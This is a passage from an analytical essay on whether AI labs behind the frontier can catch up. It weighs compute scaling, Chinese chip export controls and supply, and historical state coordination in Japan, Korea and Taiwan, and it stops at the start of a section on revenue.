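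ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + *β* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, its "secret sauce." The remainder is specific to each model.

Mertens and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect on the log-odds by *β* gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Methods that spread to everyone added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first and last periods. A lab in late 2024 therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than a lab in early 2023 to reach the same score (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5).

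The table below shows how Mertens and colleagues explain two changes over those years. The best score rose from 30.2%, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% fell. These scores are adjusted for lucky guesses.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
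|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods that spread to everyone | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that difference alone would account for more than the whole improvement. By another calculation in the paper, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

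OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so the one used here, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outsider's guess. It may well be too high, since it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without guesses like this one, and compute remained the main driver.

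The value of *β* is a bigger source of doubt, because it fell to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers. With that value, compute still contributes most of the 2.5 points, but its share falls to 1.7, or about two-thirds, and shared methods contribute the other 0.8. The study also left out reasoning models such as o1 and R1. Including ten of them reduced compute's estimated contribution to progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

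### Reaching yesterday's level

Below the frontier, know-how matters much more. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. They estimated that Microsoft and Nvidia were about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show that they are more efficient than small developers, so the study provides little evidence about whether the leaders have better proprietary techniques. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom.

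The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Part of the 50-fold fall, which is measured from Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, depends on compute used to train an earlier model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining. The larger model had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. The saving is real for a follower that can start from a large model that another lab has already trained.

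Falling costs help a follower reach an old level without bringing it closer to the current one. Suppose a leader scores 80% on the test, and a follower with the same methods has a tenth of the compute. The follower's odds are lower by a factor of 2.2, so it scores 65%. Then better methods spread to both labs and make compute go 7.5 times further, which doubles both labs' odds. The follower rises to 78%, almost the leader's old score, and the leader rises to 89%. The ratio between their odds is still 2.2, and it grows if the leader also buys more chips.

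Followers could therefore make no progress toward the frontier despite an 8,000-fold fall. That fall also applies to a very modest score, which a model first passed in January 2023. Nobody has shown a comparable fall for the scores that leaders reach today.

### Rich followers and poor ones

xAI is the best example of a follower with plenty of compute. Elon Musk started the company in 2023, and in 2024 it built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. By July 2025 its Grok 4 was close to the best models in the world. No newcomer without that many chips has come so close so quickly in general ability, which suggests that compute can buy a place near the front.

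Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the ECI, although by Epoch AI's speculative estimates it used 7.6 times as much training compute (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 6.6 × 10²⁵). By Mertens and colleagues' main estimate, that much extra compute should have doubled Grok 4's odds of a right answer. If each compute figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 30. Still, an eightfold difference in efficiency is well within the range that Mertens and colleagues found between models from a single company.

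xAI's later record is not much better. It is now part of SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data center in the world, yet Gul's list of frontier companies in late November did not include it.

DeepSeek had far fewer chips. Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute is fairly solid, because DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of training data. The guess that o1 took ten times as much is speculative, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If the guess is right, R1 matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the training compute. On obscure facts, however, o1's odds of a right answer were 2.1 times R1's, close to the 2.2 that Mertens and colleagues' estimate implies for a tenfold gap. Their estimate comes from a different test, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, reasoning plausibly takes less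 compute to copy than knowledge, which a model picks up mostly in pre-training.

### Chips that two governments restrict

Chinese labs can't simply order more chips, as Musk did. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later loosened the rules for one older chip, Nvidia's H200. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 of 2022 but has more memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export it. Under the published conditions, a chipmaker could ship to China at most half as much of a product as it shipped to American users.

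The American government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then held up most of the chips, because it wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without explaining why.

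Renting compute was easier than buying it for most of 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay from May, points out that no rule capped how many chips a Chinese company could use remotely, including newer ones that it could not legally import. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rented.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already provide such compute have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an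 exception for American companies. Chinese firms that kept their H200s abroad to satisfy Beijing may now face problems under the US rule.

The rule counts compute as significant above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek ran R1's reinforcement learning on 512 chips of about the same speed, and training V3, the base model, would take about five months on 760. A Chinese lab could therefore still rent enough compute to repeat what DeepSeek did in early 2025 without triggering the rule, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model today.

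Smuggling is the remaining foreign source of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics also look suspicious. Over the fifteen months from April 2024, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's October newsletter. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, but the prices per server were typical of AI servers.

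*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this is about a million H100s, well within Epoch AI's range. That is a lot for China but less than a twentieth of the computing power that Nvidia will produce in 2026.

### What China makes itself

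Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is far larger, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

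Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to a chip quickly. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory and are designed for processing users' prompts, so they are probably of limited use for training. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make, and the company has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to build a cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with fast memory (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the cluster would take about half a year's output.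 Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s.

One of China's largest existing AI data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is about the same size. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used their cooling capacity to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that Horinger runs about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s. The margin of error is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

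If all of Horinger's chips worked on one model at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is optimistic for Huawei chips, they could repeat R1's training in a day and a half. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them six months, while Colossus 2 could do it in about two weeks at the same efficiency. China has more than enough chips to train last year's models, but a lab that needs six months for each large run can't try many ideas at that scale.

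According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. This seven-to-one ratio between countries doesn't give the ratio between labs, because many companies share each country's chips and Chinese companies also rent some chips in other countries.

### Do export controls work?

People who favor export controls argue that Chinese labs would be closer to the frontier if they could buy freely. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. (It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This can't be squared with Epoch AI's figures, by which a 26-fold increase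 would match Nvidia's output for 2026.)

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Software is a large part of the problem. In July 2025 Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

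Opponents of the controls argue that scarcity makes followers more efficient and gives China a reason to build its own industry. Chinese companies have found ways to serve more customers with fewer chips, for instance by having each chip handle many requests at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), though Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips there. Cockerill's success in Belgium is a precedent for the worry that controls encourage foreign rivals.

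The evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient is weak. If it did so reliably, Chinese developers should be unusually efficient in Mertens and colleagues' data. Converted into compute, their developer effects imply that Alibaba's Qwen models were about 7 times as efficient as small developers' models, compared with 6 times for Google's and 5 times for Meta's. DeepSeek's models were less efficient than any of these, though the data don't include R1, which might have improved its result. Leaders can also adopt any compute-saving method that DeepSeek publishes.

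The argument about domestic industry is stronger, but it concerns a later period. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. A policy could therefore hold Chinese labs back this decade and still create a serious competitor to Nvidia in the next. The Chinese government seems to accept this tradeoff, since it has kept its own labs from getting H200s.

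It is hard to tell how much the controls have affected Chinese labs. The labs have trailed American leaders by about seven months on average since 2023, and the controls were in force throughout. Perhaps the controls made little difference, or perhaps the labs would have caught up without them. Six of the largest Chinese labs also have only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so some would have bought fewer chips than the American leaders even in an open market.

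### The tenfold gap

By a rough calculation, some combination of distillation, good engineering and other advantages seems to be worth about a threefold increase in compute to Chinese labs. New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress works out to about 3.5-fold a year. If a leader's training runs benefit from both, its effective compute grows almost ninefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about 13 months behind. The average Chinese lag is seven months, which corresponds to an effective compute gap of only 3.5-fold rather than tenfold.

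This calculation uses worldwide chip supply as a stand-in for individual labs' training runs, and tenfold is a round number. If leaders' runs have grown faster than the chip supply, a tenfold gap would mean a shorter lag, and followers would have less to make up for.

Its result is still close to Epoch AI's own conclusion. After comparing invention, imitation and distillation, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference. It expects the compute gap between American and Chinese labs not to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It doesn't rule out a follower catching up despite having less compute, especially if there is another breakthrough as large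 as reasoning models.

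## State coordination

A follower that can't afford enough chips may turn to its government. Before 1914, German banks and the Russian state raised capital for latecomers. After 1945, the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also chose which industries to build, arranged the loans and decided which firms deserved them.

### Investments that pay only together

A shipyard needs steel, and a steelworks needs customers such as shipyards. Suppose each costs $100 million to build and brings in $130 million if the other exists, but only $80 million if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of the other project going ahead at *p* expects to get back, in millions of dollars,

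80 + 50*p*

This is more than 100 only if *p* is above 0.4. If both investors think *p* is lower, neither builds, although they would have made $60 million together if both had built. A government can get both to build by promising to cover a $20 million loss. If both investors believe the promise, both build, neither loses money, and the government pays nothing.

Rodrik (1995) argues in *Getting interventions right* that this coordination failure held back South Korea and Taiwan around 1960. The problem is serious only if some necessary inputs are hard to import (otherwise the shipyard could buy foreign steel), production is much cheaper at large scale, and the country has a skilled workforce but little capital. South Korea and Taiwan both had nearly all their children in primary school, while about 60% was normal at their level of income.

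In industries with large plants, newcomers may also struggle to borrow. According to Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990), doubling the volume of production commonly cuts unit costs by about 20%. At that rate, a newcomer with an eighth of the leader's volume has almost twice the leader's unit costs (1 ÷ 0.8³ ≈ 1.95). Private lenders may be unwilling to cover the newcomer's losses until it grows.

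A latecomer's government can also see which industries the leaders built and in what order, so it knows what to aim for. Of these arguments, only this one describes an advantage of backwardness, because a country that is further behind can see more of the steps ahead of it.

### Loans with conditions

Japan's coordinator was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982) treats it as the leading state actor in the country's growth. Until the late 1960s, no foreign technology entered Japan without MITI's approval, which the ministry gave only when it thought an industry was ready. MITI also pressed foreign patent owners to lower their royalties. Japanese firms would probably have paid more if they had bid against one another. Johnson rejects the idea that Japan got a free ride on American technology, because importing it was a central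 part of the ministry's work.

South Korea relied mainly on credit. Its government nationalized the banks after a military coup in 1961. The economist Alice Amsden describes the resulting three levels of interest rates in The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990). Adjusted for inflation, rates were 15% to 20% on the unofficial market and about a quarter of that on bank loans to important firms. The most favored firms got foreign loans at negative real rates. A plant that earned 8% a year would have lost money if it borrowed on the unofficial market but made money with either of the other two kinds of loan.

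Many governments have given firms cheap loans with poor results. Amsden's book *Asia's Next Giant* argues that Korea did better than Turkey or India because it demanded performance in return. Firms that sold in the protected home market also had to meet export targets negotiated with the government. Exports are a fairly reliable measure of quality, since a foreign buyer has no reason to accept a bad ship to please Korean officials. A firm could still meet its target by exporting at a loss, but Amsden found that Korean firms generally met theirs by improving quality and productivity.

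The Korean government shared the risk of Hyundai's shipyard by guaranteeing the company's foreign borrowing and helping it get its first order. When a shipping slump led customers to cancel orders in 1975, President Park Chung-hee required Korean refineries to ship their oil in Korean-owned tankers. Unlike the promise in the earlier example, this requirement imposed a burden, because the refineries could no longer choose foreign-owned ships.

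Taiwan's government used tax breaks and state-owned companies more than cheap loans. It supervised construction of the island's first plant for PVC, a common plastic, and handed the plant to a private businessman in 1957. Later it forced the four private PVC producers into a joint venture with the state oil company, which could supply a cheaper raw material than the one they imported.

Rodrik finds some evidence that these investments supported one another. The real return on capital in Korean manufacturing rose from 9–18% in the mid- to late 1950s to 16–38% in 1967–72, during an investment boom that would normally have lowered returns. However, early levels of schooling and unusually equal incomes and land ownership statistically account for almost 90% of both countries' growth from 1960 to 1985. Rodrik thinks these conditions allowed intervention to work, but they might also have produced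 fast growth with less intervention.

Exports may have mattered more as a check on subsidized firms than as a cause of growth. Korean exports began to grow rapidly in 1964, when export incentives were only about 10% better than in the previous two years and worse than in 1959–60. Rodrik concludes that investment drove growth and that exports paid for the imported machinery.

Wade, who favors such policies, warns against assuming that everything a successful country did helped it. He also thinks the same methods would achieve less elsewhere. The United States wanted strong allies on its defense perimeter, and world trade was expanding quickly when the three countries entered Western markets.

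### Measuring Korea's heavy-industry drive

In January 1973 Park's government began to promote steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It feared that American troops would leave, and it wanted the industries needed to produce weapons. Foreign lenders had been doubtful, and the World Bank had helped block an earlier steel project on the grounds that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Korea's planners modelled their plans on Japan's experience and borrowed parts of its 1958–68 economic plan.

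Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compares the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing, before and after 1973. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(output) = industry's usual level + effect of the year + *β* × targeted + controls + remainder

with a separate *β* for each year. Targeted and other industries had grown in similar ways from 1967 to 1972, which makes the comparison more credible. They then diverged, and the difference lasted after Park's assassination in 1979 ended the drive.

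| Outcome | Average change in targeted industries relative to others |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Value added per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |
| Chance of a comparative advantage in exports | +10.6 percentage points |

The output estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 60% to 230%. The estimate falls to about 77% when Lane uses broader industry categories, which let him include data back to 1967. Output also rose much more than productivity, so most of the growth came from additional workers and machines.

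Industries that bought a lot from the targeted sectors also grew faster. For each additional percentage point of its inputs that came from those sectors, an industry outside the program had about 4.4% more value added after 1973. Suppliers to the targeted sectors gained little. The export gains were largest in the 1980s, after the government had withdrawn most of the support, so anyone judging the drive in 1979 would have missed much of its effect.

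Lane's results are good evidence that a government can build industries that private lenders won't finance. They don't establish that the drive made Korea richer, because Lane didn't count its costs. The economist Ian Little calculated that the return on investment in Korea fell from 31% a year in 1963–73 to 18% in 1974–79, and blamed the drive. Earlier studies of Korea and Japan, which used weaker methods than Lane's, found that industries with more government help did no better than others, or did worse.

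### Two projects from one ministry

MITI's record in computing includes a success and a failure. From 1976 to 1980 it brought five rival companies, including NEC and Toshiba, into a joint project on chipmaking. The companies knew IBM was planning computers with much denser chips, which they had to learn to make. The project cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid roughly 40%. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had most of the world market for memory chips.

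In 1982 MITI started the Fifth Generation project to put Japan ahead of every other country in computing. It aimed to build computers that could reason by formal logic and converse in ordinary language, using many processors designed for logic programs. The government spent around $400 million on the project over about ten years. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted the specialized ones. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

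The same ministry worked with much the same companies in both cases, so incompetence probably doesn't explain Fifth Generation's failure. The chip project had a known target, while Fifth Generation's planners had to guess what computing would become. Two projects can't prove a general rule, but the contrast is what we would expect if coordination works better for followers.

### China's coordination problem is chips

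The coordination problem in Rodrik's model arises when a needed input is hard to import. Most AI followers outside China don't face this problem, because companies such as Meta and Mistral can order Nvidia chips. American export controls have created the condition in China by making advanced chips hard for Chinese labs to import. Chinese chip software improves when labs train models on it, but labs avoid it until it has improved, so chipmakers and labs would each benefit if the other moved first.

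The Chinese government's spending fits this diagnosis fairly well.

| Instrument | Announced | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | AI companies |
| Bank of China financing plan | January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over five years | Companies throughout the AI supply chain |
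| National venture capital fund | March 2025 | Target of 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, including private money | AI, quantum technology and other new fields |
| Shanghai's AI vouchers | July 2025 | 1 billion yuan ($140 million) | Renting compute, using models and buying data |

These sums can't be added together, partly because the chip fund is the main investor in the AI fund and partly because loans and private money aren't gifts from the state. But the chip fund is almost six times the size of the AI fund, which suggests the government thinks chips need coordination most.

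The government also creates customers for Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. Reuters reported the same month that new data centers with state funding had to use them. Like Park's order to the refineries, these rules guarantee a young industry some sales.

The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to master chips and other core technologies, and for AI to spread throughout the economy. A related program set a goal of 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A country can meet that goal without having the best models.

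Some of the investment has been wasteful. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the data centers that local governments and their partners had rushed to build were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Chinese officials could get credit for a new data center even if hardly anyone used it, whereas Korean firms had to find foreign buyers to keep their state support.

The chip policy has had some success in model training. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that the model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, by the end of June 2026. But helping the chip industry can hurt a lab. DeepSeek had trouble with Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use, according to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times. The delay in importing H200s, described earlier, similarly hurts labs for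 the benefit of Chinese chipmakers.

China has also begun to protect its labs' inventions. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through apps or APIs. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. American labs could therefore keep learning from most of what Chinese labs publish, unless officials apply the rules more strictly than the draft suggests.

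### What the Chinese labs owe the state

DeepSeek has received little direct support from the state. It grew out of a side project at High-Flyer, a hedge fund, which paid for its research and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began. Moonshot relied on private investors, above all Alibaba, which invested about $800 million. Alibaba funds its own models with profits from online shopping and cloud computing.

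Z.ai owes the state much more. It came out of Tsinghua University, a public institution. In March 2025, investment companies owned by three local governments put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into it, more than Z.ai spends on research compute in a typical recent year. Even so, its GLM-5.1 scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the ECI when the two came out in spring 2026. State money may have helped Z.ai stay competitive, but it hasn't put the company ahead of privately funded Chinese labs.

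An earlier public project helped less directly. In 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Few people used it, but Tang Jie, who led the work, also co-founded Z.ai, so the experience was useful to a company that still builds models.

The state probably contributed most to DeepSeek through the public universities that educated most of its staff. This did not require the government to single out DeepSeek for support.

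Direct support could matter more as training costs rise. However, the entire $8 billion national AI fund would cover only about a year and a half of OpenAI's recent spending on research compute, at $5 billion a year. The fund must also last for years and support many companies.

### Other governments with followers

Several other governments are trying to create or support AI developers of their own.

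| Government | Main program | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, announced in February 2025 | €20 billion, public and private | Smaller public computing centers, but no frontier lab |
| France | Public supercomputing, a stake in Mistral and a drive to attract data centers | €109 billion in mostly private pledges | BLOOM (2022) and Mistral's models |
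| South Korea | A contest to build a national model, begun in August 2025 | About 530 billion won ($390 million) | Several open models, none at the frontier |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models from a state research institute, and very large data centers | Not fully public | Falcon 180B, briefly among the best open models in 2023 |

None of these programs has produced a frontier lab. The European plan may also be too slow, since xAI's Memphis data center had as many chips as one of the planned gigafactories before the EU announced them.

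France's most direct attempt was BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained on a public supercomputer. It was about as large as GPT-3 but came out two years later and was weaker in English. Mistral has done much better, mainly with private money. Its largest investment in 2025 came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

The Emirati case suggests that buying compute isn't enough. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used for R1. Falcon's developers placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while R1 matched o1 in mathematics. R1 came out sixteen months later and benefited from better public methods, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, but it still shows how much the results from a given amount of compute depend on what a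 lab knows.

South Korea has come closest to repeating its old method. It chose five teams, gave them chips, data and money, and planned to eliminate one about every six months. The goal was at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Benchmark scores are a worse target than exports, because training a model for a test is easier than persuading customers to pay for a weak one. Sales to foreign users would be a closer equivalent to exports.

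In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams at once. One of them, Naver, had broken a rule requiring original work by using weights from Alibaba's Qwen in part of its model. The rule makes sense if the purpose is independence, but it also denies Korean labs one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Park's government, by contrast, was willing to use Japanese steel technology.

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that middle-sized powers can't protect an AI champion at home and re-enter the world market later, as South Korea and Taiwan did in other industries. Those countries were growing faster than the rest of the world, so their firms had become more competitive by the time protection ended. An AI champion could fall further behind while protected. Rules that make other companies buy its models would raise those companies' costs, and they might then ask for protection too.

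The argument is strong against closed markets. Amsden notes that Koreans saw no foreign cars on their roads for 25 years, and an economy limited to domestic AI for even two years could lose a great deal. The argument is weaker against Korea's contest, which subsidizes several teams without stopping anyone from using Claude or Gemini. Leicht also describes the American government cutting off foreign access to Fable 5 in 2026, so a country may reasonably pay for a weaker model of its own as insurance against losing access, even if it never expects to catch up.

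### Central direction and the frontier

Frey argues that central coordination is better for catching up and decentralized competition is better for invention. By 1980, Japanese carworkers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes. Japan then fell behind when the most important advances moved to software. France and Italy also grew quickly under state guidance after the war but adapted badly to the computer revolution.

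A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose nobody knows which method will work, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. A ministry that puts everything into one guess has only that 10% chance, but if ten labs guess independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Once the method is known, the ministry has the advantage. If a useful plant costs $1 billion, a firm with $100 million can't build one, but a ministry that pools the money of ten such firms can.

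Frontier AI needs both independent guesses and very large plants, so the distinction between them is less helpful than it was for cars. Only about three leading American labs compete, each with enormous resources, and Frey regards this concentration as a danger to innovation. In 2025 he cited language models' scores of about 5% on the ARC reasoning test as a sign that scale was insufficient, but GPT-5.5 has since scored 79% on a harder version, which weakens that part of his evidence.

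China isn't simply a centrally directed follower either. Dozens of Chinese companies build models, and Gul describes them as competing as fiercely with one another as with foreigners. The state directs the chip industry much more closely, and chips are where China has the clearest target to copy. This arrangement is close to the best one under Frey's theory, but Frey worries that it won't last, because Chinese credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable companies, while firms with weak connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative.

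### Leaders have governments too

The American government also helps its companies, which offsets some of the support followers get from their governments. Johnson thought MITI's real American equivalent was the Department of Defense, which also picks goals and works closely with industry to reach them. In 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A 2022 law provides $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States, not much less than China's third chip fund.

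Foreign governments support the leading labs as well. The Emirati state investor MGX bought into OpenAI in 2024. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in early 2026. The Gulf states have helped fund the companies that their own model developers are trying to catch up with.

Equal subsidies narrow the relative gap in spending between a leader and a follower. Suppose a leading lab spends $20 billion a year and a follower spends $1 billion. If each gets another $2 billion from its government, the leader goes from spending 20 times as much as the follower to about 7 times as much. But if the follower's government splits its $2 billion among ten labs that each spend $1 billion, each ends up with $1.2 billion, and the leader still spends about 18 times as much as any one of them. Having many competing labs helps China try different methods, but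 it makes it expensive for the state to close the compute gap for any one lab.

Governments can also slow their own leading labs. According to Leicht, an American executive order gives the government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. The delay also makes followers wait longer for a model to learn from. When Fable 5 was cut off, Anthropic lost foreign customers, but any foreign lab that hoped to distill the model also lost access to it.

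## Whether following pays

A government can fund an unprofitable lab for years, but most labs eventually have to earn back what they spend. A firm has a second-mover advantage if it earns more by entering a market after a rival than it would have by entering first.

The advantage of coming second differs from an advantage of backwardness, which grows with the distance to the leader. A lab that matches a new model within a month may profit from coming second even though it was never far behind. A lab two years behind has much more to copy, which can lower its costs, but by the time it finishes, several others will probably be selling the same thing cheaply, so it may earn less from following.

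### What imitators spend

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) gives the best-known measurements of imitation. It uses data from American firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and counts all of an imitator's costs, including applied research, prototypes, factory equipment and the start of production and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

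Individual cases varied widely around the averages. In about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. In about one case in seven it was no cheaper, usually because the innovator knew more about the field than its rivals. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

These ratios cover products that worked. The innovator also paid for products that failed, which an imitator can avoid, so the full saving from imitation was probably larger. Imitation looks even cheaper in AI, but the comparison is loose because figures such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million leave out most of the costs that Mansfield and his coauthors counted.

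### Who owns the customers

Followers don't always profit, even when imitation is cheap. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, describe three things that protect a pioneer: a technological lead, early control of scarce assets, and the difficulty customers have in switching. But late entrants can use the pioneer's investments for free, wait until they know which technology and market will succeed, enter when the technology changes abruptly, or exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

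Lieberman later became one of the strongest skeptics of first-mover advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Much of the early evidence came from surveys of surviving firms, which left out failed pioneers. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records instead and found that 47% of pioneers had failed.

David Teece argued in 1986 that when a product is easy to copy, the profit often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and a service network. His examples included the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and quick repairs, but EMI had no strong American service network. General Electric had one and led the market by the end of the decade, while EMI left the business.

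Teece's argument applies only to followers that own such assets. General Electric owned them, but a small lab that copies a model cheaply may have no customers to sell it to.

### Revenue and losses

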